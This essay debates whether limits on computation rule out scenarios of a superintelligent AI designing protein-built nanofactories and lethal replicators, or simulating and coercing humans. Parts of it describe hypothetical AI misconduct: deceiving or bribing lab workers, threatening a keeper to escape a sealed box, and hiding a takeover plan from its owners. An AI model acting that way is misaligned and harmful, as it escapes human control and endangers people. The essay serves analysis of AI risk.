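# Do limits on computing power rule out superintelligence scenarios such as designing nanotechnology or simulating human minds?

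## The scenarios and the computing they seem to need

People who warn that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity sometimes describe how it might do so, such as by designing working machines at the scale of molecules without a laboratory, or by predicting a person so well that it can steer them. Critics answer with the computational-limits argument, which holds that these scenarios are implausible because no computer could in practice finish the calculations they require in a useful time, however clever its program. Defenders reply that an intelligent agent rarely needs the exact calculation, and much of the dispute is about how close to exact the plans have to be.

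Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people can. A superintelligence is far better at such work than any person.

### The nanofactory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the best-known scenario in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In it, an AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many firms that make proteins to order and mail them back. It bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins in a beaker. The proteins form a crude nanofactory, a machine that builds other machines molecule by molecule, which then builds more advanced machinery. The end product is what Yudkowsky calls diamondoid bacteria, tiny self-copying devices made of a diamond-like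 material that run on sunlight and take their carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. They spread around the world, perhaps by joining into miniature jets that travel on the jet stream. They then enter people's bloodstreams and hide there until a timer goes off, killing everyone within the same second.

The engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea for the diamond-like machinery in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. The blog essay *Engineering Wet Programmable Nanosystems* summarizes the proposal. Sufficiently precise tools would place individual atoms, mostly carbon, in exact positions to form rigid parts, which nanoscale motors would drive. Nobody has such tools, but companies already sell proteins, which fold into small working devices by themselves. In Yudkowsky's plan, a factory made of proteins would therefore build the diamond-like one. In an earlier version, a chapter in the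 Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) likened the protein stage to a ribosome, the part of a cell that reads genetic instructions and assembles proteins from them. He guessed at a turnaround of about a week from the moment the AI could solve the protein folding problem, which means predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. Some laboratories already advertised delivery within 72 hours.

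Yudkowsky calls the scenario his "lower-bound model", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this much and might well think of something better. A critic who finds a step that cannot work has therefore shown that the bound is too high, but would need a further argument to show that a superintelligence could do nothing else dangerous. Yudkowsky bases the bound on existing analyses of what nanotechnology could physically achieve, but these do not settle what it would take to design such technology by computation alone.

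*Contra EY* (2022), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong about a week after Yudkowsky's list, is the clearest guide to why so much computing would be needed. It breaks the plan into engineering steps: design proteins that can form a nanofactory, adapt them to the firms that take more or less anonymous orders, design the lethal replicators, then send off the blueprints and take over. It objects that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the AI would complete these steps without the trial and error that human inventors need.

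That assumption makes the calculation much more demanding. An engineer who can build ten bad prototypes needs only rough calculations, because each failure helps correct the next design. An AI whose plan must work the first time, with little or no experiment, has to get the same knowledge by reasoning alone. It must know how each protein folds, whether the folded pieces join up properly in a beaker that a stranger is stirring, what the resulting factory will build, and how its products will behave in the upper atmosphere and in blood. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that a million training runs of failing to build nanotechnology would cost too much, and that an AI attempting something drastic on a world scale does not get a thousand failed tries, because people would notice. He concludes that any system able to do such things must generalise far beyond what it trained on. The critics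 conclude from the same shortage of trials that no calculation could supply all the knowledge the plan needs.

### The simulated mind

The other scenario needs no chemistry. In it, the AI models a human mind closely enough to control the person it belongs to.

*AGI Ruin* lists, among dangerous systems, an AI that can treat humans as manipulable machinery and has any two-way channel to them. Yudkowsky's reason is that people understand their own minds poorly. Optical illusions and hypnosis show that odd inputs can have effects few would have guessed. He compares a person facing a superintelligence to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's plans and still not see why the air comes out cold. Human operators, he says, are "not secure systems". He doesn't specify how the AI would find the words that work. A computationally demanding method would be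 to build a brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to behave as a particular person's brain would, and try out sentences on it until one succeeds.

In an older thought experiment, an AI uses simulated minds as a threat. It is confined to a sealed computer and can communicate only through a text terminal. It tells its keeper, Dave, that unless he lets it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago, and asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. If the copies outnumber the original by millions to one and none can tell that it is a copy, Dave seems far more likely to be a copy than the original.

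To run one million copies of Dave through those five minutes in real time, the machine must do the work of a million brains at normal speed. Carrying out the threat would take far more computing. A million copies living a thousand years each would have a billion years of experience in total, and to finish within one year the machine would have to run the equivalent of a billion brains at once. The threat might also work on someone who merely believed it, in which case the AI needs no simulations. Dave can also ask how the AI copied his brain when it knows him only through typed text, an objection that applies however much processing power the AI has.

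### What makes a calculation expensive

A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding two numbers, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The largest scientific supercomputers perform roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. Whether a task is feasible often depends less on raw speed than on scaling, which is how the computation a method needs grows with the size of the problem, N. For example, N might be the number of atoms in a molecule or cities on a route.

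A method that takes N^3 operations for a problem of size N has polynomial growth, meaning that N is raised to a fixed power. At N = 100 it takes a million operations, a trivial number. If the number of operations grows exponentially instead, as 2^N, a problem with N = 100 takes about 10^30 operations, which would take the supercomputer some 40,000 years, and each further unit of N doubles the time. Better hardware hardly helps with exponential growth. On a machine a thousand times faster, the N^3 method can handle problems ten times as large in the same time, while the exponential method goes only from N = 100 to N = 110.

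Calculations that scale polynomially can also take too long to run. A bacterium contains roughly 10^11 atoms, and an N^3 calculation on that many would take the same supercomputer around 30 million years.

The travelling salesman problem shows that the number of possible answers can be a very bad guide to how much computing it takes to find the best one. A salesman has to visit N cities once each and return home by the shortest route. Ten cities allow 181,440 different round trips, and thirty allow about 4 × 10^30, so a computer that checked 10^18 trips every second would need about 140,000 years for thirty cities. A method from the 1960s avoids checking every trip by building the best full route out of the best partial routes, which takes roughly N^2 × 2^N operations. For thirty cities that is about 10^12 operations, or a millionth of a second at 10^18 operations per second. The growth is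 still exponential, and a hundred cities would take the same machine about 400 million years.

The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (in polynomial time). No known algorithm solves all cases of an NP-hard problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe that none exists, but nobody has proved it. This is the open question of whether P, the class of problems computers can solve in polynomial time, equals NP.

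Hardness results of this kind usually describe the hardest instances of a problem. Other instances can be much easier. For example, specialists have found routes through tens of thousands of cities and proved that they are the shortest possible.

The travelling salesman problem also takes far less computing if an approximate answer will do. As long as a detour is never shorter than the direct road, a polynomial-time method guarantees a route at most 50 per cent longer than the best one, and common rules of thumb usually come within a few per cent. How accurate the answer needs to be depends on its use. A delivery route that is 3 per cent too long wastes some fuel. A designed protein whose predicted shape is slightly off may still work, or it may fail to join up with its neighbours, which would prevent the factory from being built.

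A problem is intractable if an algorithm could solve it in principle, but not with the time and machines available. It is uncomputable if no algorithm can solve it on any machine, however long it runs. The standard example, which goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, is deciding for every possible program whether it will eventually stop. Participants in the AI debate sometimes write "incomputable" when they mean intractable, which makes their claims sound more absolute than they are.

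*Contra EY* argues that an AI can simulate its inventions instead of testing them only if two things are true. Physical systems must be computable, and the AI must be able to compute them efficiently, which requires either that P equals NP or that the problems the AI cares about are not NP-hard. The second condition is the one in serious dispute, and *Contra EY* leaves out some ways to meet it. The AI might also make do with approximate answers, or steer its designs towards the easy cases of a hard problem.

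### Physics, computation and information

Doubts about these scenarios come in three forms that people often run together, though the remedy for each is different.

Physics may not allow a diamond-like device to copy itself in open air from sunlight and a few gases, in which case no amount of computing would produce one. This doubt applies less to simulated minds, because brains are physical objects that already do whatever minds require. Some might argue that a digital copy of a person would not be conscious, but it wouldn't need to be if an AI used it only to predict that person's behavior.

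A goal may also be physically possible but require more computation than is available. For example, a working set of proteins might exist among the sequences an AI could order, but no search or simulation it can run would find it in time. Better algorithms and bigger machines can solve this problem.

The AI may also lack the information it needs, in which case more computing power won't help. *AGI Ruin* makes this exact with the rule that each bit of evidence can rule out at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. Yudkowsky uses the rule to show how much can be learned from little evidence, since twenty well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in a million. But the rule also limits the AI. A random six-digit code is one of a million possibilities, so the AI needs about twenty bits that bear on the code, and a year of conversation with its owner supplies none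 of them if the code never influenced anything the owner said. Dave's retort, the impurities in the vials and whatever the hired stranger does to the beaker are also examples of missing information.

In practice, the doubts about computation and information are connected, because missing information can increase the computing needed. Each yes-or-no fact that the AI doesn't know about the beaker doubles the number of situations its design has to work in, so forty such facts make about a trillion situations, unless the design is sturdy enough that most of those facts don't matter. Conversely, one measurement can make a long calculation unnecessary.

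The question here is mainly about computation, and it is separate from whether anyone can build human-level AI. Human engineers are intelligent even though they cannot simulate a bacterium atom by atom, so a proof that no machine could do it would not make human-level AI any less likely. *Contra EY* assumes that AGI will arrive. It even grants that such an AI could eventually get nanofactories and kill everyone, after decades of research carried out through humans, but it disputes that the AI could do this quickly and without experiments.

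## The case that the computation is unavailable

*Contra EY* sets out two conditions an AI would have to meet to skip experiments, but it doesn't estimate how far short an AI would fall. Other critics have tried to estimate this from how quickly real problems get harder as they get bigger. A computational physicist, who gives the most detailed of these critiques, also judges each step of Yudkowsky's plan.

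### Why more intelligence might buy little

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, made the general argument in early 2014 in two guest posts on the novelist Charlie Stross's blog. He was arguing against a "hard takeoff", in which an AI designs a smarter AI, which designs a smarter one still, at ever shorter intervals, so that a godlike machine exists almost at once. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he calls this scenario almost certainly wrong because the difficulty of most real problems grows much faster than their size.

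Naam's main example is chemistry. Chemists have used computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing than it did then, yet when Naam wrote they still struggled to predict how proteins fold or how a drug behaves in the body. More hardware can help so little because the computation required can grow steeply with the number of atoms, N. A trillion times more computing lets a chemist handle a million times as many atoms if the computation grows as N^2, but only about forty more atoms if it doubles with each one. For exact calculations on molecules, it grows exponentially. For the fastest approximate methods, it grows as N^2, but Naam points out that these are also the least accurate, so an AI that relied on them might get a wrong answer.

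Naam then supposes, by analogy, that designing a mind is an N^2 problem, so a mind twice as intelligent is four times as hard to design. If a human team with intelligence 1 builds an AI with intelligence 2, the AI can do twice as much design work as the team, but it can build a successor only about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself, at 2.83. The next generation gains 19 per cent and the one after that 9 per cent. Intelligence never exceeds 4, twice that of the first AI. In Naam's original post, which Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes at length, the successor was only 70 per cent as intelligent as its maker. Naam later corrected that figure, which follows only if the human team could build nothing smarter than itself.

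The second post used a reader's spreadsheet to generalise the calculation. If difficulty grows as intelligence raised to the power *p*, a mind of intelligence *I* can build one of intelligence 2 × *I*^(1/*p*), and growth stops at 2^(*p*/(*p*−1)). At *p* = 3 the ceiling is 2.8, and at *p* = 2 it is 4. Naam is right that any *p* above 1 rules out a runaway in this model. But the ceiling rises steeply as *p* approaches 1, and at *p* = 1.1 it is 2,048, about a thousand times the intelligence of the first AI. So the argument depends on the value of *p*, and the computing power needed to model molecules is no evidence of that value. The model also leaves out better hardware arriving from elsewhere. An early reply, *The singularity is still closer than it appears* (Hertling, 2014), compared the whole question to Drake's equation, which estimates the number of alien civilizations by multiplying quantities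 that nobody knows well.

Naam's evidence from outside chemistry is the chip maker Intel, where tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processors design better processors, which then run the software for designing the next ones. This loop helped to drive Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, but the doubling time stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence against an automatic intelligence explosion. It also doesn't fit the N^2 model very well, because that model predicts gains that shrink towards zero, although Intel could offset some of the growing difficulty by spending more.

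In September 2026 Naam returned to the subject in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, using measurements instead of the analogy. He estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He relies partly on data from OpenAI showing that, without human help, its models completed only 86 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes.

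Two months later METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of another AI company, Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and none of it to faster growth in the computing used for training, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Anthropic redacted a lot of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which one of the company's founders accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. People still direct the research, so the finding doesn't establish a self-sustaining loop, but the acceleration is the opposite of the shrinking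 gains in Naam's early model.

I would be a mistake to read "no explosion" as "not much smarter than us" in any case.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds that runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, but that growth can be faster than exponential without running away. An AI that was good enough at the particular problems involved could design a nanofactory without an intelligence explosion, so the critics also have to show that a much smarter machine couldn't solve those problems.

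Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, comes closer to that claim. In Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* (2018), he wrote that theorists have proved some mathematical problems will always be challenging or even impossible for computers, and that intelligence is similarly a collection of tasks of very different complexity. He was writing about jobs, and notes that NASA now employs far more programmers and mathematicians than it had human calculators in the 1960s, because each advance in computing opened up new problems that needed people to work out methods. But the proofs also apply to any method a person could follow, so they don't show that people will keep an advantage over machines. In Cosmic Log's *Prediction* (2025), Myhrvold says human-level AI needs at least one more "miracle", the ability to create a new abstract concept and reason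 about it, but adds, "I think we'll get there".

Gwern rejects the complexity argument but has given its fullest statement. The argument is that most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are in hard classes such as the NP-hard problems, which nobody can solve except at small sizes. The best agent therefore solves problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, gains slightly more by doing so, and changes the world only slightly. The argument needs every step to be true, and Gwern disputes them all, partly because agents rarely need exact answers to the hardest cases.

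Cryptography is the best example of a hard problem stopping even a very intelligent opponent. The investment firm Pebblebed points out that a sound cipher forces an attacker without the key to solve a problem that nobody can solve efficiently, and argues that such problems occur often enough in ordinary settings to constrain an AI. But cryptographic problems, unlike those in biology, are chosen because they are hard. Protein folding was on Naam's list of hard problems. *Introductory Notes* (2026), in the journal *Dædalus*, recounts how AlphaFold has since predicted protein shapes without computationally intensive simulation from first principles.

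### Systems without a shortcut

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram gives a reason why some problems might have no shortcut. He treats everything that happens in nature as a computation. Sometimes a formula gives the result directly, as when astronomers calculate an eclipse a century ahead without following the Moon through every hour in between. Other systems are what Wolfram calls computationally irreducible, meaning that working out what they will do takes about as many steps as the systems themselves go through. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, a conjecture that brains, computers and natural processes are at most equivalent in the sophistication of their computations. If the conjecture is right, no AI could systematically find shortcuts for predicting natural processes.

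Wolfram illustrates the idea with cellular automata, which are rows of coloured cells that change step by step under a fixed rule. Some very simple rules produce patterns that look random. He trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of one automaton to predict the second half of each pattern from the first. It usually got the simple patterns right. On the complicated ones it was often vaguely right but wrong in the details, and once a prediction went slightly off, it got steadily worse. Wolfram had similar results with the three-body problem, in which three masses move under one another's gravity.

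A network of this size is tiny by current standards, and its failure can't prove that no shortcut exists. Wolfram himself calls the three-body result only another piece of evidence. Irreducibility also limits only how many steps anyone can skip, so a fast computer can still predict an irreducible system by running through the steps sooner than the system does. But computers simulate molecules much more slowly than the same processes happen in nature.

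Wolfram adds, however, that every irreducible system also contains "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects of its behavior that can be predicted with limited effort. A neural network's ability to forecast the weather, for example, depends on whether the feature people care about falls into such a pocket. Scientists concentrate on these pockets, and engineers have built much of their technology around them.

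Irreducibility is a more serious obstacle to releasing nanomachines than to designing them. An AI could design a nanofactory around stiff, simple parts whose behavior is easy to predict, but it couldn't choose the chemistry of the atmosphere or of several billion people's blood. Wolfram's principle still gives no way to tell in advance how much of either task is reducible.

### The band gap of a crystal

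The computational physicist's 2023 essay is more useful here because it starts with a calculation he knows professionally. He grants that an AI could look up all the practically relevant laws of physics, but asks how much it could work out from them in the time available.

His test case is the band gap, a range of energies that the electrons in a material cannot have. It determines the colour of an LED and which light a solar cell absorbs, and transistors depend on it. He asks how long an AI would take to calculate the band gap to within 1 per cent for a material that nobody has measured, given its crystal structure and chemical makeup.

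In principle, the answer comes from the Schrödinger equation, ĤΨ = EΨ. The wavefunction Ψ describes all the electrons together, E is their total energy, and Ĥ represents the contributions to that energy, including the repulsion between every pair of electrons. Because of this repulsion, a physicist can't solve the equation for one electron at a time.

To store the wavefunction on a computer, one can divide space into a grid with K points in each dimension. Each electron then has K^3 possible positions, so N electrons have K^(3N) possible arrangements, each of which needs its own number. A unit of table salt, one sodium and one chlorine atom, has 28 electrons. With a very coarse grid of 10 points per dimension, its wavefunction takes 10^84 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is the most naive way to store it, and the total can be reduced. For instance, electrons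 are interchangeable, which cuts it by a factor of up to about 3 × 10^29. That still leaves more than 10^54 numbers to store before starting to solve the equation.

Physicists therefore use density functional theory (DFT), which works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of the full wavefunction. On the same grid, the density takes only 1,000 numbers, however many electrons there are, and the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of electrons. But nobody knows the exact form of one term, which represents part of the interaction between electrons, so physicists have to approximate it.

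The physicist compares two approximations. The local density approximation (LDA) treats the electrons around each point as if they were part of a uniform soup. It is fast, but often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The GW method, named after the two quantities it multiplies, represents the interaction more accurately and costs more. The cost of LDA typically grows as N^3 and that of GW as N^4, where N is the number of valence (outer) electrons. He assumes that a 128-core computer takes one minute for an LDA calculation on 100 electrons, which gives these times:

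| Valence electrons | LDA (N^3) | GW (N^4) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | about 17 hours | about 2 years |
| 10,000 | about 2 years | about 19,000 years |

The physicist acknowledges that the table assumes both methods have the same prefactor, the constant that multiplies N^3 or N^4. Real programs have different prefactors, so the times are only illustrative. The growth rates still apply, and simulating ten times as many electrons takes a thousand times as much computing with LDA and ten thousand times as much with GW. For comparison, a small protein of a hundred amino acids has about 4,000 valence electrons, not counting the surrounding water.

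The 19,000-year figure also assumes a small computer. A machine 100,000 times faster could do that calculation in about ten weeks if the work divided up perfectly, but it would need about 1,900 years for 100,000 electrons. An AI with a secret plan might not be able to use such a machine. The physicist points out that if a model spent half its computing power on proteins, its owners might replace it with a more efficient one, or investigate why it was so slow and discover the plan.

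More computing power wouldn't make GW itself more accurate. In the comparison he reproduces, a quick version of the method gets some band gaps wrong by 20 per cent or more. The full version is sometimes almost exact, but it is off by 7 per cent for calcium oxide, 11 per cent for zinc oxide and 8 per cent for diamond, which has an extremely simple structure. He concludes that no current technique can guarantee 1 per cent accuracy for an arbitrary material. The comparison dates from 2006, so it is weak evidence of how accurate the best later methods can be.

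Computational physics is still useful because its users seldom rely on it for the final answer. To find a new material, they run a rough simulation on thousands of candidates and discard perhaps 90 per cent, run one that needs more computing power on the rest, and finally make a few in the laboratory. Errors in the simulations do little harm because laboratory tests catch them. An AI whose plan must work the first time has no such check, and I think this is the strongest part of the critics' case.

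The physicist also makes a stronger claim, that mathematics itself strictly limits how accurate a calculation can be if it has to finish. Some such limit must exist for any given computer, but he doesn't derive it, and he later says that the limits for this problem are still unknown. He can't rule out that machine learning will help, although in his experience it speeds up calculations without making the underlying physics more accurate. He is more hopeful about quantum computers in the long run. So the example shows that known methods fall short, but not that every possible method would. He also warns that difficulty varies by many orders of magnitude between properties, and that the band gap is far from the hardest to calculate.

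### The five steps of the nanofactory plan

The physicist then applies this reasoning to Yudkowsky's scenario, which he divides into five steps. He asks whether an AI could succeed at each step within the first few tries, "with zero or extremely minimal experimentation". He calls a step that fails this test "incomputable", meaning intractable.

| What the AI must model accurately enough | Verdict | Reason |
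|---|---|---|
| People, so that the laboratories don't catch on | Easily tractable | It only has to pass for human in brief exchanges, though it can't remove every risk of a suspicious or monitored worker |
| Proteins, to build the first nanofactory | Unlikely to be tractable | It must predict how the proteins interact with everything around them, not just their shapes |
| The first nanofactory, so that it builds a second | Intractable without any mistakes, but granted | Mistakes at this stage carry little risk |
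| The second nanofactory, so that it makes a weapon | Probably intractable | Human bodies and their surroundings vary too much |
| The whole planet and everyone's physiology, to kill nearly everybody | Probably intractable | Conditions vary too much to coordinate the devices, and a partial attack would alert the survivors |

The band-gap example bears most directly on the protein step of the plan. If the nanofactory receives its instructions as electrical signals, the AI has to predict the electrical properties of the factory's parts, which again requires quantum calculations. One uncertain model would then depend on another. If the factory took its instructions from dissolved chemicals, the AI could skip the electrical predictions, but it would still have to predict how the proteins fit together and move.

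The physicist puts the chance that at least one of the five steps is intractable at above 99 per cent. He presents the verdicts as guesses and says he is not an expert on brain simulation or bioweapons. His logic is sound as far as it goes, since a plan fails if any necessary step fails. Suppose the AI is certain to manage the first and third steps and has a one-in-five chance at each of the others. If those chances are independent, its chance of completing the plan is 0.8 per cent, which matches his figure.

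The chances are probably not independent. An AI that could design a working protein factory without experiments would have to be far better at modelling molecules than anyone is today, so it would also be more likely to manage the weapon. If success with the proteins raised its chance at each of the last two steps to three in five, it would complete the plan about 7 per cent of the time, and the physicist's 99 per cent would fall to 93. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that the last few percentage points depend on his assumption of independence, which he doesn't defend.

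The physicist's standard also combines a shortage of computing with a shortage of information. The AI can't rule out by calculation that a laboratory worker is suspicious, because it doesn't know who works there, and it also lacks information about the exact state of the atmosphere. He makes an exception for the second nanofactory, which the AI may get wrong because errors there matter little. An AI might likewise accept errors in the proteins and order another batch if the first one failed. He answers that experiments take time, lead to mistakes and risk discovery, but this is no longer a claim that the computation is unavailable.

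The last two steps look so hard partly because he requires them to work on almost everyone. That requirement fits Yudkowsky's scenario as written, in which everybody dies within the same second. But an attack that killed half of humanity would also be a catastrophe, and it could leave far more room for error in modelling bodies and weather. Not every weapon would need a model of each victim either, since some poisons already kill people of widely varying physiology.

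The physicist chose this plan because Yudkowsky calls it a lower bound. The physicist reasons that if the best-known plan is intractable, perhaps every plan is. He doesn't claim to have shown that, and he allows that an AI might take over by another route. His case against the nanofactory is strongest for the protein step, where the AI needs accurate predictions about a large molecular system and can't use laboratory experiments to correct them.

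## The reply that an agent does not need exact solutions

The physicist judged Yudkowsky's plan by whether the AI could get every step right within its first few tries. Much of the reply to the critics is about how strict such tests should be, since an agent can usually achieve its goal without an exact answer.

Gwern develops this reply most fully, going through the complexity argument step by step. But refuting that argument wouldn't show that an AI could design a nanofactory.

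### Hard problems that people solve anyway

In *My responses to GASARCH’s P vs. NP poll*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says it is a very common misunderstanding that P ≠ NP would stop computers from replacing human mathematicians. He says P ≠ NP suggests only that robots that had overtaken us would, like us, still lack a general-purpose way to automate mathematical discovery. In another passage, which Gwern quotes, Aaronson says that robots trying to defeat humanity would "merely need to be smarter than us", with better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones we got from evolution. They wouldn't have to solve arbitrary NP problems in polynomial time.

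For example, programs beat the best human players at the board game Go, although nobody can compute perfect play. On boards of arbitrary size, working out which player can force a win is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and possibly harder. According to an analysis that Gwern cites, professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning with each move, so a program can be much better than they are and still be far from perfect.

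A hardness proof applies to a method that must handle every case, always return the best answer and never rely on chance. Gwern lists several ways to give up one of these demands. A randomised method may sometimes be wrong, but running it a few times can make an error less likely than a cosmic ray causing a computer error. Other methods are slow only on rare inputs. Quicksort, a common sorting method, can take about half a trillion comparisons to sort a million items, but usually takes fewer than 30 million. The rare inputs matter mainly when an opponent can choose them. An agent may also be able to change the problem, or alter its surroundings so that it has less to predict.

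Actual cases of a problem can be much easier to solve than the worst case. For example, the satisfiability problem asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable can meet every condition on a list, and it is NP-hard. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen, whose software translated a planning problem about satellites into a satisfiability problem with 19.89 million variables and about 70 million conditions. The number of possible choices has nearly six million digits, but the software found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to reverse a choice. Rintanen also notes that planning problems of this kind are unusual in being so large and still often easy, so the result doesn't carry over to every application.

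Problems that people care about usually have some structure that a program can exploit. In a travelling salesman problem, for example, two neighbouring cities are about equally far from any distant third city, so a program can rule out most routes without checking them. Aaronson therefore dismisses an essay in which the AI researcher François Chollet uses the "No Free Lunch theorem" to argue for limits on AI. The theorem holds that no method outperforms brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. Aaronson considers this trivial and thinks it doesn't show what an AI can do.

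Approximation makes the biggest difference. Gwern's example is a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, for which researchers had by 2007 found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. According to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP* page, Yuichi Nagata found the best known route in October 2025. It is about 7.5 million kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record, and at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible route. Nobody knows the length of the shortest route, so the comparison uses a lower bound that a program established in 2007, meaning a length that no route can beat.

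Proving that a route is the shortest takes far more work. Helsgaun, Chvátal and colleagues did it for the largest case Gwern mentions in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (2009). Cook, Espinoza and colleagues needed 250 years of computer time, spread over many processors, for the shortest walk through 49,687 British pubs. An earlier tour of about half as many pubs had taken ten months, so if the two figures are comparable, doubling the number of pubs took 300 times as much computing. Still, Cook argues in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* that the popular belief that nobody can solve realistic examples exactly ignores nearly 70 years of mathematics. In 1949, 50 cities counted as a moderately large problem.

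The world tour also partly supports the critics. No agent, however intelligent, could shorten the present route by more than 0.0471 per cent, so greater intelligence would add almost nothing on this problem.

More importantly, approximation works for finding short routes because a program can calculate the length of any route exactly, and so can always determine which of two routes is shorter. Molecular design may lack such an exact measure. The physicist's approximate methods get the band gap itself wrong, and without a measurement nobody can be sure by how much. An AI can search cleverly through protein designs and still choose a bad one if its method of scoring them is inaccurate. Gwern is right that an agent can accept a design that is merely good, but the agent still has to be able to tell that the design is good.

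### Speed and small advantages

A complexity class describes how the work grows with the size of the problem, but not how long any particular case takes. *Reasons to care* (2013), a theorist's defence of research on P versus NP, accepts that after a proof of P ≠ NP, the next task would be to estimate how many operations problems of a given size need. Gwern points out that two agents facing the same growth can differ enormously in speed. Careful programming and specialised chips can make a calculation several orders of magnitude faster, and a powerful agent can also use more machines.

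Extra computing power does little for a method whose running time grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Pointing to faster machines is therefore a good reply to the critics only where someone has already found an approximate method that is accurate enough and whose running time grows polynomially. The complaint about missing operation counts applies less to the physicist than to Naam, because the physicist gave running times, although only illustrative ones.

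The complexity argument also assumes that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly larger rewards. Gwern answers with cases in which a small advantage brings a large reward. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. A delivery company with a profit margin of 3 per cent would raise its profits by about a third if better planning cut its costs by 1 per cent.

Small advantages can also add up. Gwern's calculation uses the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results. A player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where *d* is the player's lead in rating points. Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was about 2882, and the top program in 2016, Komodo, was rated 3358. That lead of 476 points gives Komodo an expected score of 0.94. If that means winning 94 per cent of games, Komodo would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time. (The expected score counts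 a draw as half a point, but allowing for draws makes Carlsen even less likely to win the match.) Much smaller advantages also add up over a longer contest. A player who wins 55 per cent of games wins 59 per cent of five-game matches, but 84 per cent of 101-game matches.

Yudkowsky's plan isn't much like a chess match, though, because it must work the first time and fails if any necessary step fails, whereas Komodo can lose two games out of five and still win the match. An AI with a 94 per cent chance at each of five such steps would complete all of them only 73 per cent of the time. Gwern's other model of compounding, a "leaky pipeline" in which success requires getting through many stages, fits the plan better. An AI that raised its chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent at each of ten stages would more than triple its chance of getting through them all, from 11 to 35 per cent, but it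 would still be more likely to fail than to succeed.

Chess also differs from building a nanofactory because a program can win just by playing better than an opponent who makes mistakes too. A nanofactory's proteins must fit together well enough to work, and no opponent's mistakes can make up for errors in them. An AI that is better at chemistry than every human chemist would still fail if the task needed ten times more accuracy than it could manage. Aaronson's remark about imperfect rules of thumb is therefore a better answer to the general claim that complexity theory protects humanity than to the physicist's doubts about the protein step.

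Gwern also argues from brains that diminishing returns can still have large consequences. A human has 86 billion neurons, roughly 113 times as many as a cat's 760 million. Each additional neuron probably contributed less than the one before, but humans went on to remake the planet and reach the Moon. Gwern makes the same point with a fable about two worms with 302 neurons each, one of which insists that larger brains could never be worthwhile because finding the way through a maze gets exponentially harder as the maze grows. That growing difficulty doesn't settle how much better one creature can be than another at getting through mazes. But people reached the Moon after a long series of experiments and failures, so their success is weak evidence about what an AI could do by calculation alone.

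An AI could also have a large effect without solving harder problems than people do. Training a human Go champion takes more than 15 years, and millions of children have to take up the game to produce one. But anyone with the hardware can copy a champion program. Gwern thinks that millions of human-level minds running on ordinary hardware would transform society even if none could do anything a clever person can't.

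### Attacks that the proof leaves out

Several people who replied to the physicist's essay compared his reasoning to a security proof. A proof that a cipher is secure typically assumes that the attacker has only the encrypted message. Intel's *Security Best Practices for Side Channel Resistance* (2019) describes attacks that infer secrets from indirect signs, such as timing, sound or power consumption. It warns that there are so many of these signs that defenders may overlook some.

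Suppose a program checks a ten-character password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. If the password consists of lower-case letters and digits, there are 36^10 possibilities, or about 4 × 10^15. Searching through all of them is intractable, but an attacker who can time the program precisely doesn't have to. The check takes slightly longer when the first character is right, so the attacker can keep that character and move on to the second. Finding the whole password this way takes at most 360 guesses.

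Gwern draws a similar lesson from the documents Edward Snowden leaked about the US National Security Agency. The agency intercepted computers in the mail to plant hardware in them, tapped private cables between data centres and inserted secret weaknesses into security software. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, but Gwern considers that difficulty one of the least important influences on a system's security in practice.

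*AI safety mindset* recommends that people who design AI systems smarter than themselves think like security engineers, because such a system may find ways to pursue its aims that nobody foresaw. As an example, it quotes a security expert's reaction to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique code that identifies its owner. The manufacturer meant people to paint it on their own valuables, but the expert suggested painting it on someone else's and then calling the police.

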